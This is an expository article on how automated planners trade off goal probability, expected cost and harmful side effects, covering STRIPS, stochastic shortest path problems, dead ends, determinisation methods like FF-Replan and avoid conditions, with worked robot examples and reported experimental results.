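# How automated planners weigh the chance of reaching a goal against the bad states a plan may enter

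## The planning problem and where the conflict comes from

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that works out in advance which actions will achieve a goal. A planner takes a description of the current state of the world, a list of the actions available to a robot or program, and the user's goal, and returns a course of action. Teichteil-Königsbuch (2012) remarked in *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems* that, where actions have uncertain results, most research has pursued one of two aims: making the goal as likely as possible to be reached, or reaching it using as little time or other resources as possible. Neither aim covers everything that happens along the way. For example, a robot can deliver a parcel quickly and reliably but break a shelf of glassware on its route.

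### Facts, actions and plans

The standard notation for planning problems comes from a robotics project at the Stanford Research Institute. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) described a then-unfinished program for robots that had to navigate and rearrange objects. The name is short for Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, and planning researchers now use it for the notation too.

In the modern, simplified form of STRIPS a state is a set of facts. Facts in the set are true and all others are false. Each action has a precondition list (facts that must hold before the robot can take the action), an add list (facts the action makes true) and a delete list (facts it makes false). Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, write a problem as ⟨F, I, A, G⟩: the facts, the initial state, the actions and the goal. If every precondition of action *a* holds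 in state *s*, the next state is

$$\delta(s,a) = (s \setminus \mathrm{Del}(a)) \cup \mathrm{Add}(a)$$

Applying an action removes its deleted facts from the state, then inserts its added facts. A plan is a sequence of actions that starts in I and ends in a state containing every fact in G.

For example, a robot might have to bring a parcel from a storeroom to an office, with a laboratory full of glassware between the two. The facts *robot-in-store*, *parcel-in-store* and *glass-intact* are true at the start. The goal is the single fact *parcel-delivered*. The robot has four actions.

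| Action | Preconditions | Add list | Delete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load | robot-in-store, parcel-in-store | carrying-parcel | parcel-in-store |
| Drive through laboratory | robot-in-store | robot-in-office | robot-in-store, glass-intact |
| Drive by corridor | robot-in-store | robot-in-office | robot-in-store |
| Unload | robot-in-office, carrying-parcel | parcel-delivered | carrying-parcel |

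One plan is to load the parcel, drive through the laboratory and unload. After loading, the state is {*robot-in-store, carrying-parcel, glass-intact*}. After the drive it is {*robot-in-office, carrying-parcel*}, and after unloading it is {*robot-in-office, parcel-delivered*}, which contains the goal. The plan that takes the corridor ends in the same state, but with *glass-intact* still in it. Both plans reach the goal in three actions. A classical planner assumes a known starting state and actions with one certain outcome each. If it searches only for the shortest plan, it ranks these two equally.

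Driving off before loading is another sort of mistake. It leaves the robot in the office and the parcel in the storeroom, and no action in the table takes the robot back, so the robot has entered a dead end. *Learning General Policies From Examples* (2025) gives the usual definition for classical planning, in which a dead end is a state reachable from the start from which no sequence of actions leads to a goal.

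The broken glass is a side effect, which Klassen and colleagues define informally as any change to the state that the plan causes and the goal did not prescribe. By that definition, the robot's new position is also a side effect, since the goal concerns only the parcel. Whether a side effect is bad often depends on the domain.

Nilsson and Fikes chose a notation that names only the relations an action changes and assumes that the rest carry over. They were reacting to an earlier system in which the programmer had to spell out everything an action left alone, for example that objects stay where they are when the robot moves. The convention cuts the search effort drastically. But if nobody writes *glass-intact* into the delete list of the laboratory drive, the planner will compute a final state in which the glass is whole, even if the glass breaks.

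### Chance, and policies in place of plans

Real robots slip and stall. A planning model can represent this by giving an action several possible effects, each with its own add and delete lists. *FONDANT* (2026) does this for planning with uncertain outcomes but no probabilities. With this approach, the laboratory drive would have one effect that deletes *glass-intact* and another that does not.

A decision-theoretic planner goes further: it uses the probabilities of the outcomes and a numerical measure of how good or bad they are. Write T(s, a, s′) for the probability that action *a*, taken in state *s*, leads to state *s*′. The probability of a whole history is then the product of the probabilities of its steps, which is how *Landmark-Assisted Monte Carlo Planning* (2025) defines it. (Determinisation, which replaces a chancy action by actions with certain outcomes, lets a classical planner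 work on such problems as well.)

A fixed sequence of actions is no longer enough, because nobody knows in advance which state the robot will be in at step five. The robot needs a policy, a rule π that assigns an action to each state. Suppose each push has a one in two chance of opening a door. After a plan of three pushes, there is a one in eight chance that the door is still shut. The policy "push while the door is shut" gets the robot through with probability 1, although the number of pushes varies from run to run.

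Adding costs gives the stochastic shortest path problem (SSP), a type of Markov decision process (MDP), which is the general model of actions with random outcomes. In an SSP, every action has a positive cost until the run reaches a goal state, where it stays at no further cost. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, write the problem as ⟨S, A, T, C, G, s₀⟩, where S is the set of states, C(s, a) is the cost of taking action *a* in state *s*, G is the set of goal states, and s₀ is the starting state.

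In *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis trace the stochastic shortest path problem to Eaton and Zadeh, who wanted to intercept a randomly moving target in the least expected time and called it a problem of pursuit. Others called it the first passage problem or transient programming before Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis used the name in their title. Their version allows negative costs.

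### Goal probability and expected cost

Two numbers describe how well a policy does in an SSP. The goal probability is the probability that the policy, started in a given state, ever reaches the goal. If S_t is the state after *t* steps, then for a starting state *s* outside the goal

$$P^{\pi}(s)=\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\Pr\left(S_t\in G \text{ and } S_{t'}\notin G \text{ for all } t'<t\right)$$

The term for step *t* is the probability that the run arrives at that step and no earlier. A run can arrive for the first time only once, so adding the terms doesn't double count. For the door, the terms are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which sum to 1.

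The expected cost is the average, over all the runs a policy might produce, of the total paid:

$$J^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} C(S_t,A_t)\right]$$

where A_t is the action taken at step *t*. If a push costs 1, the door costs 2 on average. Some authors stop the sum at the moment of arrival, as *Risk-Aware Motion Planning and Control under Unknown Dynamics with Hybrid Observations* (2026) does. That changes nothing, since the goal is free. In a run that never arrives, though, the sum has no last term.

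The two measures can rank policies differently. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) gives a small example. From the starting state, one action reaches the goal in a single step, and another reaches it through a chain of *k* intermediate states. Both reach the goal with probability 1, so a planner that maximises goal probability ranks them equally, however large *k* is. If each step costs 1, the total costs are 1 and *k* + 1.

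Expected cost has a different weakness, which the definition of the SSP rules out by assumption. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis call a policy proper if it reaches the goal with probability 1 from every state. They require that at least one proper policy exist and that every improper policy have infinite expected cost from at least one state. Without the second requirement, a robot could keep its expected cost low by circling forever in a zero-cost loop. That requirement holds automatically when all costs are positive, but the first must still be assumed. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) lists both as standard.

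### When no policy can rule out failure

When actions have probabilistic outcomes, Kolobov and colleagues define a dead end as a state *s* with P*(s) = 0, where P*(s) is the highest probability of reaching the goal that any policy achieves from *s*.

To see what a dead end does to expected cost, look at the equation that the lowest achievable cost J* has to satisfy in an ordinary SSP, the Bellman equation:

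$$J^*(s)=\min_{a}\left[C(s,a)+\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,J^*(s')\right]$$

The cost of a state *s*, written J*(s), is the cost of the best action there plus the average cost of the states that action may lead to. If *d* is a dead end whose only action costs 1 and leads back to *d*, the equation becomes J*(d) = 1 + J*(d), which no finite number satisfies. Value iteration, the standard method, updates its estimates repeatedly, so it adds 1 to the estimate for *d* at every pass and never converges. If every action in some other state has even a tiny chance of leading to *d*, that state has infinite cost too.

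In an example from Teichteil-Königsbuch, an action costing 1 leads to the goal with probability 0.9 and otherwise to an intermediate state. A second action, also costing 1, leads from there to the goal or to a dead end with equal probability. The goal probability is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. If waiting in the dead end costs nothing, the expected cost is 1.1. If each step spent there costs 1, the expected cost diverges, while the goal probability remains 0.95.

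The general argument is short. Let *c* be the smallest cost of any action outside the goal. A run that never arrives pays at least *c* at every step, so after N steps

$$\text{expected cost so far} \;\geq\; \left(1-P^{\pi}(s_0)\right)\times c\times N$$

If the goal probability is below 1, the right-hand side grows without limit as N grows. A policy that fails once in a million runs therefore has infinite expected cost, just like a policy that fails half the time.

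This is harmless if the robot can be sure of avoiding dead ends. Some policy then has a finite cost and is preferred to every policy that risks a dead end, however small the risk and however long the detour. But when no policy can avoid dead ends with certainty, they all have infinite cost, so cost can't be used to rank them. Kolobov and colleagues give the example of climbing Mount Everest, where every route carries some risk of death. The probability of reaching the goal is still well defined in such cases. In an example from *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, one action reaches the goal with probability 1/2 and the other with probability 3/4, and both otherwise end in a state with no way out. The second action is clearly better, even though the SSP has no solution.

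Finite costs can guide a choice only if the planner also rewards reaching the goal or penalizes failure. One way to keep costs finite is to stop adding them once the robot is stuck, since a robot with a flat battery uses no further resources. But a planner that only minimizes cost will then prefer to get stuck early, because driving straight into the nearest stairwell adds the cost of just one step.

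### Side effects that end the task and side effects that do not

Dead ends are bad because the goal can't be reached from them, but other states are bad for reasons unrelated to the goal. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) sorts harmful side effects by seven properties, including severity, reversibility and whether the system can avoid them. The property that matters most for a planner is exclusivity, meaning whether the side effect prevents the system from completing its task.

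A side-effect state is one that a side effect has made undesirable. It is terminal if it is a dead end, and passable if the robot can still reach the goal from it. A drone that flies into a tree and is too damaged to continue is in a terminal side-effect state. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (Grover, Zubia and colleagues, 2026) uses such a drone to compare a path close to trees, where a gust can cause a collision, with a path farther away. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a real example of a passable side-effect state, in which a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal faeces and continued its cleaning cycle, smearing them around the house.

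Whether a bad state is terminal or passable does not depend on how serious it is. A robot that gets stuck under a sofa without doing any harm has reached a terminal state if nobody comes to free it. Klassen and colleagues recall Stuart Russell's example of a robot that goes to fetch coffee and kills everyone in its path. The deaths are all passable because the robot still gets the coffee.

Maximising goal probability already penalises terminal side-effect states, because every run that enters one fails. If a policy flies a drone into a tree in 4% of its runs, its goal probability can be at most 0.96. But the penalty doesn't depend on severity, so a drone that falls on a pedestrian lowers the goal probability by as much as one that lands in a hedge with an empty battery.

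With a passable state there may be no such reason. Return to the STRIPS problem and compare two states that differ only in whether *glass-intact* holds. No action has that fact among its preconditions, and the goal does not mention it. So the same actions are available in both states, with the same costs and the same chances of leading onward. The highest goal probability is equal in the two states, and so is the lowest expected cost. A planner that computes only these two numbers will treat whole glass and broken glass as interchangeable, and the quality of its search makes no difference. (If shards on the floor slowed the robot down, a little of the damage would show up as cost. It would measure the robot's delay, though, and not the loss of the glass.)

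Saisubramanian and colleagues observe that side effects that stop the task are relatively easy to identify, but those that don't are typically hard to spot at design time. Much of the research on avoiding side effects deals with the second kind. For example, *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) assumes that the side effects it treats are undesirable and do not hinder the task.

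A planner can also compute the probability that a run ever enters a given set of bad states. Grover and colleagues do this for safety requirements, and they simplify the calculation by stopping every run as soon as it enters a bad state or a goal state. This doesn't change the result when the planner checks one requirement at a time. It would be a mistake for a planner that has to weigh damage and delivery together, because a run stopped at the broken glass would count as a failed delivery even though it could have continued past the glass.

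### Four routes for a delivery robot

The following example, invented for illustration, puts the conflict into numbers. A delivery robot can take any of four routes to its destination. On three of them it may break glassware, which never stops it. The longer routes succeed less often because the battery may run out. The robot pays the full cost of its route whether or not it arrives, and nothing after that, so all the costs are finite even though no route is certain to succeed. Arrival is worth 100, in the same units as the costs, and the net value of a route is

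$$\text{net value} = 100 \times \text{goal probability} - \text{cost}$$

| Route | Cost | Goal probability | Damage probability | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 96 |
| Corridor | 5 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 90 |
| Yard | 10 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 80 |
| Outside | 12 | 0.90 | 0 | 78 |

Direct has the lowest cost and the highest probability of reaching the goal, so it would have the highest net value whatever positive worth the user put on arrival, not just 100. The other three routes would keep their order as well.

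Direct is also by far the most destructive route. In 100 deliveries it would arrive about 98 times and break something about 30 times, so at least 28 deliveries would succeed but leave broken glass, and these add as much to the net value as clean ones do. Outside never breaks anything, but it has the highest cost and ties with Yard for the lowest goal probability.

Each step down the table lowers both the net value and the probability of damage, so no route is best on both measures, and the user can't rule any out without giving something up. The trade-off varies from step to step. Going from Direct to Corridor loses 6 points of net value and lowers the probability of damage from 30% to 5%. Going from Corridor to Yard loses another 10 points but lowers the probability only to 2%, and going from Yard to Outside loses 2 more points and lowers it to zero.

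## Why a short, direct plan can be the worse one

In the four-route example, Direct has the lowest cost and is also the most likely to arrive. In many other problems, the shortest plan is more likely to fail than a longer one, and a planner with no probabilities in its model cannot detect this. Such a planner still won the first international competition for planning under uncertainty, in 2004.

### Planning as if every outcome were certain

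Classical planners are fast because their heuristics confine the search to states that seem likely to lead to the goal. Determinisation brings that speed to problems whose actions have uncertain outcomes. *FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) describes two forms. Single-outcome determinisation keeps one outcome of each action, usually the most likely, and deletes the others. All-outcomes determinisation turns every outcome into a separate action with a guaranteed result, and the planner can choose whichever helps it reach the goal.

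A gripper might lift a block with probability 0.75 and otherwise drop it on the table. In the single-outcome model, lifting always works. The all-outcomes model has two actions instead, one that always lifts the block and one that always drops it. Yoon and colleagues noticed that their planner sometimes found plans faster with the all-outcomes model, and their best explanation was that the dropping action puts a block on the table in one step instead of two.

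Their program, FF-Replan, takes its name from FF, a classical planner by Hoffmann and Nebel. It works as follows:

1. Determinise the problem once, before the robot moves.
2. Give FF the simplified problem, with the robot's current state as the starting state. FF returns a sequence of actions.
3. Work out which state each action should lead to, and store every state on the path in a table, together with the action to take there.
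4. Execute the action stored for the current state and observe the result.
5. If the new state is in the table, repeat step 4. If it isn't, return to step 2.

The loop ends when the robot reaches the goal. It works well when a surprise leaves the goal within reach. If the gripper drops a block, FF plans again with the block on the table, and the robot needs only a few extra actions. But if the surprise is a dead end, no plan can reach the goal from there, and the run fails. Replanning happens only after something has gone wrong, so it is good enough only if the robot can still recover by then.

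The all-outcomes version guarantees that every action it chooses begins some sequence with a non-zero probability of reaching the goal, but a one-in-a-million chance is enough to meet that condition.

### The climber on the roof

Little and Thiébaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, examined which problems defeat this approach. The blog post *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* retells their simplest example. You are stuck on a roof because your ladder has fallen down. If you call for help, someone will certainly put the ladder back. You could also climb down without it, with a 40% chance of falling and breaking your neck. Thiébaux and Little (2008) wrote the problem out in planning code, where the goal is to be on the ground and alive. (Their introductory comment speaks of a 50-50 chance, but the code has 0.4.)

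Climbing down the wall takes one action, while calling for help and then using the ladder takes two. The climber will most likely survive the climb, so the single-outcome model contains only a climb that never fails, and FF-Replan chooses it. The all-outcomes model contains a safe climb and a fatal climb as separate actions. If each counts as one step, the shortest plan is the safe climb, so the planner makes the same choice. With either model, the climber dies in 40% of runs, and the planner can't replan after a death.

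To compare the two plans properly, suppose that arrival is worth 100, climbing costs 1, and death costs nothing beyond the lost goal. Let *w* be the cost of calling and waiting for the ladder. Then

$$\text{climb: } 0.6\times 100-1=59 \qquad\qquad \text{call for help: } 100-w$$

Climbing is better only if the penalty for waiting exceeds 41, as it might on a burning roof. On an ordinary afternoon, with a waiting penalty of 5, the longer plan is worth 95 and the shorter one 59. These figures are biased toward climbing because they include no penalty for death itself. If the user set that penalty at 1,000, climbing would be better only if the penalty for waiting exceeded 441. FF-Replan ignores these values and compares only the number of actions, one against two.

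Yoon and colleagues proposed a less optimistic variant, hindsight optimisation. The planner draws a random outcome for each action at each future moment, makes a plan for that one future, and records the plan's first action. After many draws, it takes the action it recorded most often. The researchers expected this to be more robust where chance matters, but it would still go wrong in the roof example. The climb succeeds in 60% of the draws, making climbing the shortest plan. In the other 40%, the planner calls for help. It therefore chooses to climb, since that is the more common first action. The method fails here because it makes each plan with the result of the climb already available, which is impossible on a real roof.

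Another of their proposals, policy rollout, does better here. The planner simulates each available action many times, lets FF-Replan finish each run, and compares the actions by their average run length. If a fatal fall counts as a run that lasts until the time limit, calling for help has the shorter average whenever the limit is four steps or more. Yoon and colleagues tested a prototype on a problem with exploding blocks, and it significantly outperformed plain FF-Replan.

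### Spare tyres

Triangle Tireworld, also by Little and Thiébaux, has the same conflict in a larger problem. A car has to cross a triangular road network. Any move may give it a flat tyre, and it then can't go on until it has fitted a spare, which only some locations have. The short route to the goal has no spares, so a flat there is a dead end, while on the long route the car can fit a spare and continue after a brief delay.

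Pineda and Zilberstein (2019), in *Probabilistic Planning with Reduced Models*, tried two single-outcome models on ten of these problems, with 50 runs of each. With the model in which a move never causes a flat, the car reached the goal 30 times in the first problem, 10 times in the second, 4 times in the third and never in the other seven. With the model in which every move causes a flat, it reached the goal in all 50 runs of nine problems and in 28 runs of the tenth, where the planner ran out of time.

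The pessimistic model works because it assumes that the car always gets a flat, so the planner has to choose a route with spares along the way. If a tyre then holds, the car is better off than planned. With the optimistic model, the planner chooses the short way, where the first flat ends the run. Pineda and Zilberstein describe 60% as the chance of a flat in one place and as the chance of no flat in another, but their counts fit the second figure. If the short way had one, three or five critical moves, and the car had a 60% chance of avoiding a flat on each, 50 runs would give 50 × 0.6 = 30, 50 × 0.6³ ≈ 11 or 50 × 0.6⁵ ≈ 4 successes respectively. Those are about the numbers they observed, so replanning seems to have rescued hardly any runs.

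Little and Thiébaux call a problem probabilistically interesting if a planner loses crucial information by determinising it. According to the blog post, their definition has three conditions:

- More than one path leads from the start to the goal.
- Where the paths part, the choice of action changes the probability of following each of them.
- There is a dead end that the planner can avoid, though not trivially. Somewhere on the way to the goal, one action carries a higher probability of ending there than another, and both actions might still lead to the goal.

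The last condition excludes several kinds of problem that replanning handles well. Blocksworld has no dead ends when the only possible failure is a dropped block. If an action leads only to a dead end, a classical planner already avoids it, because no plan that includes it reaches the goal. And if a dead end is equally likely whatever the robot does, knowing the probabilities can't help a planner avoid it.

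The post also claims that a determinising planner will do worse than a probabilistic one on any problem that meets the conditions. The Triangle Tireworld results show that this is too strong, since one of the two determinisations did very well there. But somebody had to pick the right outcome to keep, and that outcome was neither the intended one nor, if 60% is the chance of no flat, the most likely one.

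Plan length isn't one of the conditions, and it doesn't determine by itself which plan is better. If every step of a plan has to succeed, the probabilities multiply. Three steps at 0.7 give 0.7³ = 0.343, while six steps at 0.95 give 0.95⁶ = 0.735, so the longer plan succeeds more than twice as often. But six steps at 0.8 give only 0.262, less than the short plan's 0.343. In general, a plan with twice as many steps is more likely to succeed only if its per-step probability is above the square root of the shorter plan's, or about 0.837 for steps at 0.7.

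### Making the likeliest path the shortest

Products are awkward for planners that add up costs. Logarithms turn them into sums:

$$-\log(p_1 p_2\cdots p_n)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(-\log p_i\right)$$

If each outcome in an all-outcomes model costs −log *p*, where *p* is its probability, the path with the lowest total cost is the most probable one. Using natural logarithms, a step at 0.7 costs 0.357 and a step at 0.95 costs 0.051. The three-step plan costs 1.07 and the six-step plan 0.31, so a planner that minimises cost now chooses the longer one. These costs also solve the climber problem, because the safe climb costs −log 0.6 = 0.51, while calling for help always works and so costs nothing.

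Jiménez, Coles and Smith, in *Planning in probabilistic domains using a deterministic numeric planner*, tested the device on problems from the 2006 planning competition. They used LPG, a classical planner that can minimise costs, and they also replanned after surprises. They compared a setting that minimised the −log *p* costs with one that accepted the first plan LPG found. With the costs, the planner solved more problems in four domains and usually needed fewer actions. In the Zeno Travel domain it solved fewer, because minimising the costs took too long. Neither setting was consistently better at solving the tyre problems. (Jiménez and colleagues describe the method as minimising the product of the failure probabilities. What it in fact does is maximise the product of the success probabilities, which can give a different ranking.)

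The device has a flaw that matters most when the robot can recover from mishaps. It scores only the intended trajectory and leaves out other ways of reaching the goal. Suppose each step of the six-step route avoids a flat with probability 0.95 and every stop has a spare, so a car on this route always arrives. The route still scores only 0.735, the probability of a run with no flats. The remaining 0.265 is spread over runs in which the car gets a flat, fits a spare and carries on, each of which counts as a separate, less likely trajectory. A three-step route without spares, on which each step succeeds with probability 0.92, scores 0.779, so the planner will choose it even though the six-step route never fails.

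The score also depends on how finely the model divides the outcomes. In the four-route example, if the only outcomes are arrival and failure, Direct has the lowest cost, −log 0.98 = 0.02. Suppose instead that the model separates clean arrivals from arrivals with broken glass, and that arrival and damage are independent. The likeliest successful outcome of Direct then has probability 0.98 × 0.70 = 0.686 and cost 0.38. For Corridor, the probability is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 and the cost is 0.103, just below the 0.105 for Outside, so the planner chooses Corridor. Corridor is much less likely than Direct to break glass, but the planner does not choose it for that reason. Dividing the outcomes by an irrelevant detail can also raise a route's cost. If the model recorded whether a clock on the Direct route showed an odd or an even minute, that would add 0.69 to the cost of Direct.

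### What the competitions rewarded

The single-outcome version of FF-Replan won the International Probabilistic Planning Competition in 2004. Each planner had 15 minutes for 30 attempts at each problem. Yoon and colleagues later added results for the all-outcomes version, which had not competed. Both versions did best at stacking blocks and delivering boxes, where an action may fail but never leads to a dead end.

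The single-outcome and all-outcomes versions both did much worse where a dead end was possible. On a problem with two routes, only one of which had spare tyres, each reached the goal in 7 of 30 attempts, while another entrant succeeded in all 30. But using the full probabilistic model is no advantage if the planner can't solve it in time. With exploding blocks, the single-outcome version succeeded 3 times and the all-outcomes version 5 times, and no other planner succeeded at all, even those that reasoned explicitly about probabilities.

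The two versions differed most on a travel problem in which the action that completes each journey has a very small probability of working. The most likely outcome of that action is that nothing happens, so no plan exists in the single-outcome model, and that version failed every time. The all-outcomes version succeeded in all 30 attempts by repeating the action until it worked.

Yoon and colleagues did not enter FF-Replan in the 2006 competition, but they ran the all-outcomes version on its 135 problems. It had or tied for the highest success rate in five of the nine domains and came second in the other four. It beat the official winner in every domain but one. Its 82% success rate on the tyre problems surprised them. They found that many of these problems didn't need a careful choice of route, and that in others the planner had apparently avoided a flat by luck. The exploding blocks problems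 were also significantly easier than in 2004. They concluded that most of the competition problems didn't test the full difficulty of planning under uncertainty, and suggested that future organisers use a replanner to help design problems on which replanning does badly.

The planning competitions responded to the dominance of determinisation by shifting to probabilistically interesting problems, according to *An Analysis of the Probabilistic Track of the IPC 2018* by Geißer, Speck and Keller.

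The 2008 winner, RFF (short for Robust FF), still used determinisation but did more of its replanning in advance. Teichteil-Königsbuch, Kuter and Infantes designed it to start from an ordinary FF plan, then look for states that the robot might reach unexpectedly and has no action for yet, and plan from those as well. Pineda and Zilberstein describe the result as covering a set of states that the robot has less than a chosen probability of leaving.

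On the six-step route with spares, for example, a single plan covers only the runs without a flat, so the car has to replan in 26.5% of runs. If the planner also prepares for every state that one flat can lead to, the car has to replan only after a second flat, which happens in 3.3% of runs. With a threshold of 5%, RFF could stop there. However, keeping the probability of replanning low doesn't guarantee the highest possible probability of reaching the goal, an objective called MAXPROB.

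Later winners relied less on determinisation. PROST, which won in 2011 and 2014, builds a search tree by sampling possible futures. It uses a determinised version of the problem only for its first estimate of each action's value.

### Leaving out some of the chances

A planner can use a model that lies between the full one and a determinised one. Pineda and Zilberstein divide the outcomes of each action into primary outcomes, which the planner always considers, and exceptions, which it considers at most *k* times in a run. They add a counter to each state that starts at *k* and drops by one with each exception. While the counter is above zero, the planner uses all the outcomes with their true probabilities. At zero, the planner uses only the primary outcomes, with their probabilities rescaled to add up to 1. The single-outcome version of FF-Replan is the special case with one primary outcome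 per action and *k* = 0.

The value of a second primary outcome was tested on a simulated racetrack, where a car may slip or accelerate in an unintended direction. The figures are each model's increase in expected cost above the lowest achievable, with *k* = 0 for the first two models.

| Track | Best model with one outcome per action | Best model with up to two | All-outcomes determinisation |
|---|---|---|---|
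| Small | 9.2% | 5.4% | 126.8% |
| Medium | 28.2% | 7.4% | 118.6% |
| Large | 48.9% | 11.5% | 102.8% |

The all-outcomes model did so badly because coasting has a small chance of pushing the car in any direction. The model treats each of these outcomes as a separate action, so the planner can plan a route around the track without ever accelerating, by choosing whichever outcome it needs at each step. Pineda and Zilberstein expect that planning for the worst case, as in Triangle Tireworld, would also perform poorly on the racetrack, and they found no general rule for choosing which outcomes to keep.

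A planner whose model leaves out some outcomes may have to replan when one of them occurs. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2019), in *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models*, point out that replanning can itself be dangerous. They describe a robot on a pavement beside a road, which slides into the road with probability 0.1 at high speed and 0.02 at low speed. If the model leaves out sliding, the robot has no action ready when it slides and must stop in the road to replan. The harm comes from this stop, even though the road isn't a dead end and the robot may well reach its goal afterwards.

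Their remedy is to use the full model only where the risk is high enough. A user specifies the features of states in which replanning would be unsafe. The planner then estimates from sample problems how likely the robot is to get from each state to an unsafe one. Where that probability is at least 0.25, the planner considers every outcome of each action. Elsewhere, it considers only the most likely outcome. The threshold therefore affects what the planner prepares for. A single step at high speed would give the pavement robot a 10% chance of sliding, which is below the threshold, but three such steps would give it a 27% chance, which is above it.

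Saisubramanian and Zilberstein tested the method on electric-car charging, a racetrack and a sailing problem, with 100 simulated runs per problem. They counted how often the agent entered a risky state without an action ready. In the charging problems, the average was between 12 and 20 with the most-likely-outcome model and zero with the mixed model. Across all three domains, the mixed model had or tied for the lowest count in 14 of 16 comparisons. On one racetrack, its count was 17.0, clearly worse than the 11.6 for a model that kept two outcomes of every action.

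The mixed model's plans also had costs closer to the optimum, at 0.3% to 17% above it, compared with 9% to 88% for the most-likely-outcome model. Planning still took less time than with the full model, with savings ranging from about 21% in one set of charging problems to over 99% on some racetracks. But the mixed model depends on the user's description of what is unsafe. If nobody marks the road as a risky place to stop, nothing in the model makes the planner account for that risk.

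## How classical planners handle states to be avoided

A user who wants to keep a robot out of certain states can write them into the planning problem. Classical planners can either rule these states out entirely or penalize plans that enter them, weighing the penalty against the length of the plan.

### Conditions that must stay false

An avoid condition is a formula, usually written φ, that must be false in every state a plan passes through, including the first and the last. In the laboratory problem, where one of the two routes takes the robot through a room full of glassware, the user could forbid every state without the fact *glass-intact*. A condition can also combine facts, such as "the robot and a child are both in the laboratory". In *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) call a plan φ-compliant if it reaches the goal without φ ever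 being true.

The simplest way to enforce the condition is pruning. Whenever the search produces a new state, the planner checks φ and discards the state if φ holds. Driving through the laboratory deletes *glass-intact*, so the planner discards the resulting state without exploring further from it. Only the corridor plan is left. The planner treats broken glass as a dead end, although the robot could drive on and deliver the parcel.

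Pruning requires a change to the planner's search. A compilation instead rewrites the problem so that an ordinary planner can solve it unchanged. Steinmetz and colleagues tested three:

- The first adds "φ is false" to the goal and to the preconditions of every action. A robot in a forbidden state then has no action available.
- Another adds a small automaton that checks φ between actions and blocks the plan as soon as φ becomes true.
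- An axiom can define a new fact, *avoid*, that is true exactly when φ is. Every action and the goal then require *avoid* to be false.

All three compilations permit the same plans, but they can make the problem much larger. Suppose φ forbids 20 different pairs of roads. The robot must leave out at least one road from each pair, and there are 2²⁰, or about a million, ways to choose which. A planner that accepts only plain lists of facts as preconditions may need a separate copy of an action for each choice. The standard translator that Steinmetz and colleagues used makes these copies, and with the first compilation it makes them for every action in the problem.

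### Recognising states that lead into the condition

Pruning discards a state only once φ is true, which can be long after the goal has become unreachable without passing through φ. For example, a robot might take a one-way lift to a basement with five rooms and ten parcels. The goal requires the robot to be back in the office, but the only way out is through a laboratory that φ forbids. The goal is unreachable once the robot takes the lift, but the search may still go through a great many of the 5¹⁰ (about 9.8 million) possible arrangements of the parcels.

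Steinmetz and colleagues use traps to detect this earlier. An ordinary trap is a set of states that contains no goal state and that no action leads out of. In their version, a set is also a trap if the robot can leave it, or reach a goal within it, only by making the avoid condition φ true. In the basement example, "the robot is in one of the five rooms" describes a trap, so the planner can reject all 9.8 million arrangements by checking this one fact.

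To find traps before the search begins, the planner lists all combinations of, say, two facts and adds φ to the list. It deletes every combination that is compatible with reaching the goal without φ. Then it deletes each one from which a permitted action could lead outside the remaining list, and repeats this step until no more deletions are needed. The planner can also learn traps during the search. When it finds that a group of states are dead ends, it identifies which of their facts explain this and from then on rejects any state with those facts.

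Another of their methods uses abstraction, which merges states into groups. If every route through the groups to the goal crosses a group in which φ always holds, no compliant plan exists. In a small example, the goal needs fact *x*, getting *x* needs fact *y*, and φ holds whenever *y* does. A grouping that ignores *x* seems to offer a shortcut to the goal. The planner tries the shortcut, finds that the last action needs *x*, and splits the group by whether *x* holds. Every route then goes through *y*, which shows that no compliant plan exists.

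For their experiment, they took six known planning domains with such conditions hidden in the action descriptions and separated the conditions out. In four transport domains, they also forbade combinations of two or three road segments. They found a permitted plan, forbade a random combination of segments from it, and repeated this until no permitted plan was left. They then withdrew the last prohibition to make the problem solvable again. Each run was limited to 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory. The table gives the number of problems solved.

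| Method | Find any plan (573 problems) | Find a cheapest plan (573 problems) | Prove that no plan exists (290 problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ false in every precondition | 43 | 34 | 37 |
| Automaton | 93 | 110 | 40 |
| Axiom | 152 | not run | 65 |
| Pruning alone | 271 | 192 | 83 |
| Pruning, two-fact traps | 279 | 196 | 125 |
| Pruning, two-fact traps and learning | 279 | 198 | 139 |
| Pruning, abstraction with up to 25,000 groups | 262 | 184 | 86 |

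Plain pruning beat all the compilations by a wide margin. Adding traps helped little when a permitted plan existed, but it helped greatly in proving that none did. On the unsolvable problems, the planner visited about 216 times as many states with pruning alone as with both kinds of trap (geometric mean). But the researchers had designed most of these problems to make the avoid condition decisive. In three of the six adapted domains, the only hopeless states caused by φ were those in which φ already held, so there were no others to predict.

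### Charging for violations

An avoid condition must be satisfied however long the detour, but users would often rather accept a violation than a very long detour. *Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2005) extended PDDL, the standard language of the planning competitions, so that users could either forbid a violation or merely prefer to avoid it. The constraint *always φ* requires φ to be true in every state of the plan, so *always not φ* makes φ an avoid condition. Other operators require a fact to be true *sometime*, *at most once* or *within* a given time. These constraints are absolute by default, and Gerevini and Long suggest using absolute constraints for legal or operating rules that are not physical limits.

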